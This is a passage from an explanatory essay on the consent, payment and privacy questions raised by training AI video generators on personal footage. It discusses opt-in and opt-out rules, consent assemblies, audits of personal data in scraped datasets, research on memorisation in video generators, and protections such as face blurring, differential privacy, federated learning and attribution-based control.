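Usercentrics, which sells software for managing consent, got milder answers. In its July 2025 survey of 10,000 internet users in Europe and the United States, 59 per cent were uncomfortable with AI training on their data, according to PPC Land. In its 2026 report, the figure for British consumers was 61 per cent (Decision Marketing's *Brits demanding greater data transparency in AI age*). Both noyb and Usercentrics have reasons to want high numbers, yet their results are far apart. This may be partly because someone can mind a practice without feeling uncomfortable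 about it, and because noyb asked about a particular company.

These questions were about personal or public data in general. A person might not mind a company training on their restaurant reviews but be furious if it trained on a video of their child. Payment may also change people's answers, as the creators' deals with Troveo suggest.

### Opt-in or opt-out

On the strictest view, a developer should train on a video only if the uploader and everyone recognisable in it have agreed. The best objection is that this is impossible for most existing footage. Zuckerman and McGrady say that many YouTube uploaders can't be identified or reached. When the BBC reported on their work, it contacted uploaders and embedded only the videos whose makers gave permission. Asking each uploader works for an article with a few clips, but a generator needs millions. The uploaders who reply would also be unrepresentative.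 For example, English-speaking researchers may find it harder to get permission for Hindi videos. Solove also argues that if every company had to ask, people would get so many requests that they would stop thinking about them.

A supporter of strict consent can answer that a company that can't reach someone still doesn't have that person's permission. Developers could still commission new recordings, so under the rule they would mainly lose old footage and footage of events that nobody can stage.

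Supporters of opt-outs want to let people who object refuse, while keeping the footage of everyone who doesn't care. Solove replies that inaction "signifies nothing". A Meta user who has never heard of the training plan hasn't accepted it by doing nothing. Mike Minton of Twitch predicted that nobody would opt in, which suggests that he didn't take silence as support either.

But silence is just as hard to interpret when the default is off. A creator who has never opened YouTube's page on third-party training hasn't refused anything. Either default decides for most people, so the disagreement is really about who should bear the consequences of their silence. The company is better placed to bear them, because it knows what it is planning and can write to its users, who would otherwise have to find out for themselves. An opt-out would be much easier to defend if the company told each uploader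 directly, waited a few months and then trained only on videos posted after the notice, though this still wouldn't help the grandfather, who has no account.

### Use without consent

Some uses may not need consent. Zheng and colleagues collect their random samples of YouTube and TikTok without asking the platforms or the uploaders. They argue that this is often the only way to get information the public ought to have, and that the ethics depend on how they handle the data. They discard each YouTube video's audio after using it to identify the language, and they archive no video. Their public statistics identify nobody, and only researchers who accept strict privacy rules can get the full lists of videos.

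A developer could similarly argue that it is hard to say what the guests have lost if the finished model can't reproduce the birthday clip or reveal anything about them, and the public benefits from the model. The argument is strong for a non-profit project that deletes its copies after training. It is weaker for a commercial developer, which may keep the clip for years and let contractors watch it to label it, and much of the benefit goes to its shareholders. People can also have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to exposure. The friend's mother might not want to help build a tool that others use to make fake videos of real people.

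Solove thinks most consent to the use of personal data is "murky", somewhere between real agreement and none, and should therefore give a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would have a duty to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. He would keep consent because some people are happy to trade their data for a discount or a free service, and a government that decided every case for them would take away that choice.

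Under these duties, the father's acceptance of the terms would let the platform store the clip and show it to viewers. Training a generator on it would probably violate his reasonable expectations, while training on a professional's public golf lessons might not, at least if the platform had clearly announced that use. Even if the father accepted a better notice, the duties would still limit what a company could do with the clip. Their weakness is the one Diamantis finds in contextual integrity. Somebody has to decide which expectations are reasonable, and companies will dispute those decisions.

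### Payment and collective decisions

The technologist Jaron Lanier, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have argued that people's data is a product of their labour and that companies should pay for it. Since one person's data is worth very little, they also want organisations like trade unions to bargain for many people at once.

The birthday video shows why bargaining matters more than the payment. At $1 a minute, a common price for creators' unpublished footage, the clip would earn $3. Divided among the father and the seven people he filmed, that is less than 40 cents each, too little to change anyone's mind about a child's privacy. If the platform paid only the father, the others would gain nothing. A group can ask for conditions as well as money. Spirit Airlines' flight attendants got health and disciplinary records removed from the sale to Google, which none of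 them could have done alone.

Groups without a union could withhold their data. Kyi and colleagues mention research on such "data strikes", and on data poisoning, in which people deliberately supply misleading data. Judging by the driving study, a strike over ordinary video would usually fail. In that study, 99 of every 100 contributors could have withheld their data without doing much harm to a fairly small model. People who can supply rare data, such as recordings of a difficult surgery, have much more bargaining power than people with birthday videos.

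Kyi and colleagues propose a different kind of collective decision, which they call a consent assembly. A public body such as a data-protection authority would invite thousands of people at random and choose a panel, typically of 30 to 200, that resembles the population. The panel would hear from the company and from independent experts, discuss the proposed use, and then accept it, reject it or accept it on conditions. The researchers suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. If circumstances changed, a new panel would reconsider the question.

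They illustrate the idea with an invented case in which a start-up wants to buy pictures that people uploaded to several platforms before generative AI existed. The assembly refuses because the uploaders could not have foreseen this use. Nobody has yet tried the idea on a real training set, so the refusal is no evidence of what an actual assembly would decide. Most usefully, the assembly includes people who have never used the platforms, which would give somebody like the grandfather a say that neither an opt-in nor an opt-out gives him.

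An assembly can also overrule people who care more about privacy than most. Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for groups with particular reasons to worry, but members of a group also disagree. A panel could reasonably set minimum conditions for everyone, such as a ban on training with family videos posted before a certain date. But it would be much harder to justify letting 75 of 100 strangers decide that a company may train on a particular child's face when her parents object.

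## What models reveal, and training on data that stays private

Whether a trained model can reproduce the birthday clip, or show who was at the party, depends on what the developer trained it on and how closely it stored that data.

### Personal data in a scraped dataset

The best evidence about what training sets contain concerns images. DataComp CommonPool is a public list of 12.8 billion web images and their captions. Its compilers meant it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to search the captions and any text visible in the images for personal details, then checked the suspicious cases by eye.

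The researchers found passports, driving licences, social security numbers and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition. Such pictures often came from news sites and blogs, so the parents may have agreed to publication there, but they are unlikely to have agreed to AI training. The researchers also matched 168 CVs to real people with public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, and estimate from this that the full collection contains at least 136,000 such CVs.

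CommonPool's download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where the original detector had found none, and 854 of those showed a real person. At that rate, between 100 and 119 million images in the full collection contain unblurred faces. Most are tiny, but some are clear. In 48 of the 854 images, the face plainly belonged to a child under 13, which would mean roughly 6 million such images overall.

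Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of a large video dataset. Such a dataset would probably contain fewer scanned documents, but more faces, voices and homes.

### How often generators copy their training clips

A model can train on a passport without reproducing it. The danger is memorisation, in which a model stores a training example closely enough to produce a near copy. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have extracted over a thousand training pictures from image generators.

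Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024), in *Frame by Familiar Frame*, examined four video generators trained on UCF-101, a small research collection. On a similarity score where an exact copy gets 1 and unrelated videos get about 0.08, the generators scored between 0.59 and 0.74. The one that copied least also had by far the worst result on a standard measure of video quality, because that measure gives better results to videos that resemble real footage, including copies. A developer who chooses models by this measure may therefore favour the ones that copy. The sample videos for three of the generators came from the developers' own websites, so they may not be typical.

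Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*. They identified the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a widely used collection of captioned videos, and gave 500 of the clips' captions to four generators. They also had a fifth generator, RaMViD, produce 1,000 videos without prompts. They counted a video as copied content if at least one frame closely matched a training frame, and as copied motion if the pattern of movement matched across several frames, whatever the objects looked like.

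| Generator | Training data tested | Copied content | Copied motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18% | 33% |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 4% | 23% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45% | 24% |

Copied motion could matter because people can be recognised by their walk. However, the paper's examples include a waving flag and a plane in flight, so the percentages don't measure how often a generator reproduces a person's gait. ModelScope also copied still pictures from the image generator it was built on in 15 per cent of tests with prompts known to cause such copying.

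*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached a milder conclusion, that memorisation was weak in the seven video generators it tested, including the commercial systems Luma, Pika and Nova Reel. The test used 1,000 WebVid captions that were not selected for duplication. The average similarity to the training clips was about 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for image generators in an earlier test. However, VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced the watermarks on its training videos.

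The two results are compatible, since Chen and colleagues looked for copying where it was most likely, and a low average can include a few exact copies. The commercial systems' low scores would also mean little if their developers never trained on these clips. *VidLeaks* (2026), which tests whether a given clip was in a generator's training set, excludes newer systems such as Wan because their training data is undisclosed. The copying rates of today's leading generators are therefore unknown. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes video as relatively underexplored.

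Duplicates and small datasets raise the risk that a model will copy its training data. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) also lists large models and heavy reliance on particular pairs of captions and pictures as risk factors. A family clip posted once should be safer than a viral clip uploaded thousands of times. But a developer who trains on the same footage 200 times also shows the model each family clip 200 times. The driving study found that this repetition barely harmed the model's loss, but it didn't measure copying. Repeating footage may save a developer from buying more, but it may also increase the privacy risk to the people in it.

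Developers can remove duplicates before training, or detect copies as the model generates them. Chen and colleagues compare the model's predictions with and without the prompt, because a prompt tied to a memorised clip shifts the prediction unusually far in one direction. Given one copied and one original video, their full test identifies the copy about 98 per cent of the time. The test protects people only while the developer runs the generator. If the model can be downloaded, anyone can remove the test, and the memorised clip is still stored in the model.

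Neither remedy helps when the user supplies the picture. Many generators can animate a photograph, so someone with a picture of the girl can make a video of her even if no generator ever trained on her.

### Four kinds of protection

Developers can protect people in training footage at different points, and the methods protect different things.

| Method | What the developer receives | What it protects | Main cost |
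|---|---|---|---|
| Face blurring | The clip with its faces blurred | The faces that the software finds | A generator can't learn faces from it |
| Differential privacy | The whole clip | What the finished model reveals about one clip or person | A worse model |
| Federated learning | Changes to the model, calculated on the owner's device | The recording itself | Heavy work for the device |
| Attribution-based control | Depends on the design | The owner's say over which outputs use the data | Largely unproven |

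Blurring faces is the simplest protection, but the CommonPool compilers' detector missed about one face in ten in their test. A three-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 5,400 frames, and one clear frame can be enough to recognise a guest. Software that tracks each face from frame to frame would catch many of the faces the detector misses. The compilers found that models that match images with text worked about as well after training on blurred faces. This is encouraging for developers whose models don't have to generate images of people. However, the models trained on blurred faces could still predict people's race and gender better than chance.

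### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results O,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

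The guarantee is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. A second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Suppose the girl appears only in the birthday clip, and that a generator trained without it would have a 1 per cent chance of being able to draw her recognisably, perhaps by producing a lookalike. The table shows how high that chance could rise if the developer included the clip, ignoring δ.

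| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance with the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | practically no limit |

These are worst cases, and the real increase may be much smaller. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little.

The usual method changes two steps of ordinary training. Each clip in a batch pulls the model's parameters in some direction. The program first cuts every pull down to a maximum size, then averages the pulls and adds random noise. Suppose three clips would change one parameter by 0.3, −0.5 and 40. The average is about 13.3, almost entirely because of the third clip. With a maximum of 1, the average falls to about 0.27, and the noise then hides much of what remains of each clip's influence. (Real programs limit the combined size of a clip's pull on all the parameters.)

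Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that the company trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2. The team gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case where it continued with the original text. Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without this protection, had memorised some passages.

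The model is also much weaker than an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. It answered 11 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary model. In a science test, it scored 52 per cent and the ordinary model scored 71. The ordinary model was newer, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. The team says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

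VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, and treats a repeated passage as a separate one. This would be a serious weakness for video, because developers cut recordings into short clips. At *Summer-22B*'s maximum clip length of 30 seconds, a three-minute birthday video would become at least six clips. If each clip is protected with an ε of 2, the guarantee for someone who appears in six of them weakens to an ε of 12, and e¹² is about 163,000. To protect the girl, the developer would have to treat all the clips that show her as one contribution. Finding those clips would probably require a face search, which brings its own legal problems.

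Private training also changes what a developer should spend money on. McKenna and colleagues trained language models with up to 778 million parameters at many levels of noise and found that the best model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Beyond a certain point, more computation hardly helps unless the developer also accepts a higher ε or finds more contributors. Each extra pass over the data also weakens the privacy guarantee unless the developer adds more noise. Repeating data is therefore a poorer substitute for new footage under differential privacy, and a developer that adopts it needs more contributors.

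Differentially private training also works against one of the main reasons for wanting private footage. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an existing language model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent to be in its original training data. They had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Before the extra training, 32.9 per cent of the claims were right. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7 per cent, but private training with ε at 8 left it at 31.6 per cent, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the topics. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary training and private training with ε at 16 could be chance. In a further experiment, privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared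 several times in the training data.

For video, this suggests that private training could teach a generator how toddlers walk, because thousands of families film that. It would teach much less about an event that only one family filmed, and filling such gaps is the best reason to pay for private video.

No developer seems to have published a large video generator trained with differential privacy, but work on images suggests how difficult it would be. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) notes that the noise added for privacy often spoils fine detail, such as human faces. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), researchers first trained a generator on blurred pictures and then continued privately on the sharp ones. The results were recognisable but far more pixelated than those of ordinary training. The method also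 weakens the privacy guarantee, since it treats the blurred version of a picture as safe to reveal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes another approach, which starts from a model trained on public data and uses private training only for the sensitive pictures. This is probably the most realistic approach for video, though it doesn't protect people who appear in the public data.

### Federated learning

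In federated learning, the developer sends a copy of the model to each phone or company server that holds footage. Each one trains its copy on its own footage and returns only the changes to the parameters, so the footage stays with its owner. A central server averages the changes from many participants, updates the model and sends it out again.

The model changes that a device sends to the server can still reveal private footage, because the device calculates them from that footage. Take a model that predicts a value from the brightness of one pixel, x, using the formula w·x + b. Training changes b in proportion to the error, and w in proportion to the error multiplied by x. If a phone sends a change of 0.16 for w and 0.20 for b, the server can divide the first by the second to calculate that the pixel's brightness was 0.8. This calculation becomes much harder when the model has billions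 of parameters and the changes are averaged over many clips, but some information can remain. Encryption can hide individual reports so that the server can read only their sum. The finished model can still memorise a clip, so a careful developer would also add differential privacy and accept its drawbacks.

Accuracy can also fall when participants hold different kinds of data, as households do. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* cites an experiment with handwritten digits in which accuracy dropped from 98.7 to 96.3 per cent. The bigger problem for video is the size of the models. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Wan model takes up 2.6 gigabytes. In each round, a phone would have to download that much and, without compression, send the same amount back. The birthday clip, at 2 gigabytes an hour, is only about 0.1 gigabytes. Developers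 can reduce the traffic by training a small add-on instead of the whole network, but the phone would still have to filter and caption its own videos, and nobody at the company could check the result. Federated learning is more plausible for a few hospitals or film archives with their own servers than for millions of camera rolls.

### Attribution-based control

Trask and Strahm want owners to keep control after training as well. Under attribution-based control, owners decide which of a model's predictions their data supports, and users decide which sources their answers draw on. For example, a hospital could let its recordings support a tool for training surgeons but not an advertising generator, and charge for each use.

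Ordinary training rules this out because it adds everyone's contributions together. In OpenMined's example, 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both make 7, so the total doesn't show which numbers were added. OpenMined proposes keeping contributions separate. One design splits a network into "experts", each trained by a different data owner, and answers each request without the experts whose owners object to it. Another keeps the data in a database that the model draws on when it answers. Encryption and secure chips would prevent the company that runs the system from copying the data it processes.

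Several of the parts exist. Trask and Strahm cite RETRO and ATLAS, language models that consult a database and match GPT-3 with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. They also cite FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of experts with separate owners. They conclude that the parts only need assembling. OpenMined's paper comes from the same organisation but is more cautious, and lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from what is specific to a source, that the specific part can be divided by owner, and that parts from different owners work well together.

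Trask and Strahm also compare the slowdown to that caused by encryption on ordinary websites. This seems very optimistic for a system that includes differential privacy, given how much that component alone increased the computation needed for VaultGemma and reduced the model's quality.

The first assumption raises a problem for video even if it is true. OpenMined accepts that control matters less for knowledge found in nearly every source, such as English grammar, which nobody owns. The same is true of how water pours. But general knowledge of how things move is much of what a video developer wants from private footage, and it would end up in the shared part of the network, outside any owner's control. A family could withdraw the look of its living room, but not the small contribution its footage made to the model's general knowledge of how children run.

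Millions of families also can't each have their own expert, because three minutes of video is far too little to train one. They would have to pool their clips and vote, or leave them in a database for the generator to consult. A generator that does this could copy the videos more closely than one that has only trained on them.

### Private but unwilling

A method can hide people's data and still use it against their wishes. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* makes this point about federated learning, which keeps a hospital's records in the building but gives the hospital no say over what the model does. Similarly, if one of the mothers at the party objects to how people will use the generator, blurring her face doesn't address her objection.

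Under strong differential privacy, a model would be almost the same without any one person's data. A developer could argue that each person therefore hardly helped to build it, but together the contributors made the model possible. The small effect of each person's data is also a reason to let people refuse, since the company loses almost nothing when one of them does.

The methods would also leave in place the main obstacles to buying household video, such as checking who made each clip and finding a legal ground for training on the personal data of the people in it. Once a company has obtained the footage and trained a model on it, strong differential privacy would help it argue that the model contains no personal data, which could spare the company from erasure requests directed at the model itself.

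Robot developers have the most to gain. Blurring removes little that they need, and thousands of workers repeat similar movements, so private training would lose less useful information. Business archives are also promising, since one contract can cover thousands of hours and the owner may have its own servers. In both cases, however, an employer usually gives the consent, and better protection could make it easier for employers to skip asking the people on camera.

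OpenMined argues that if owners could choose which predictions to support, most would support at least some. A developer could test this without building the whole system. It could ask a few thousand phone owners for their videos, offer some of them a working opt-out and a stated ε, and see whether that group agrees more often than the rest.
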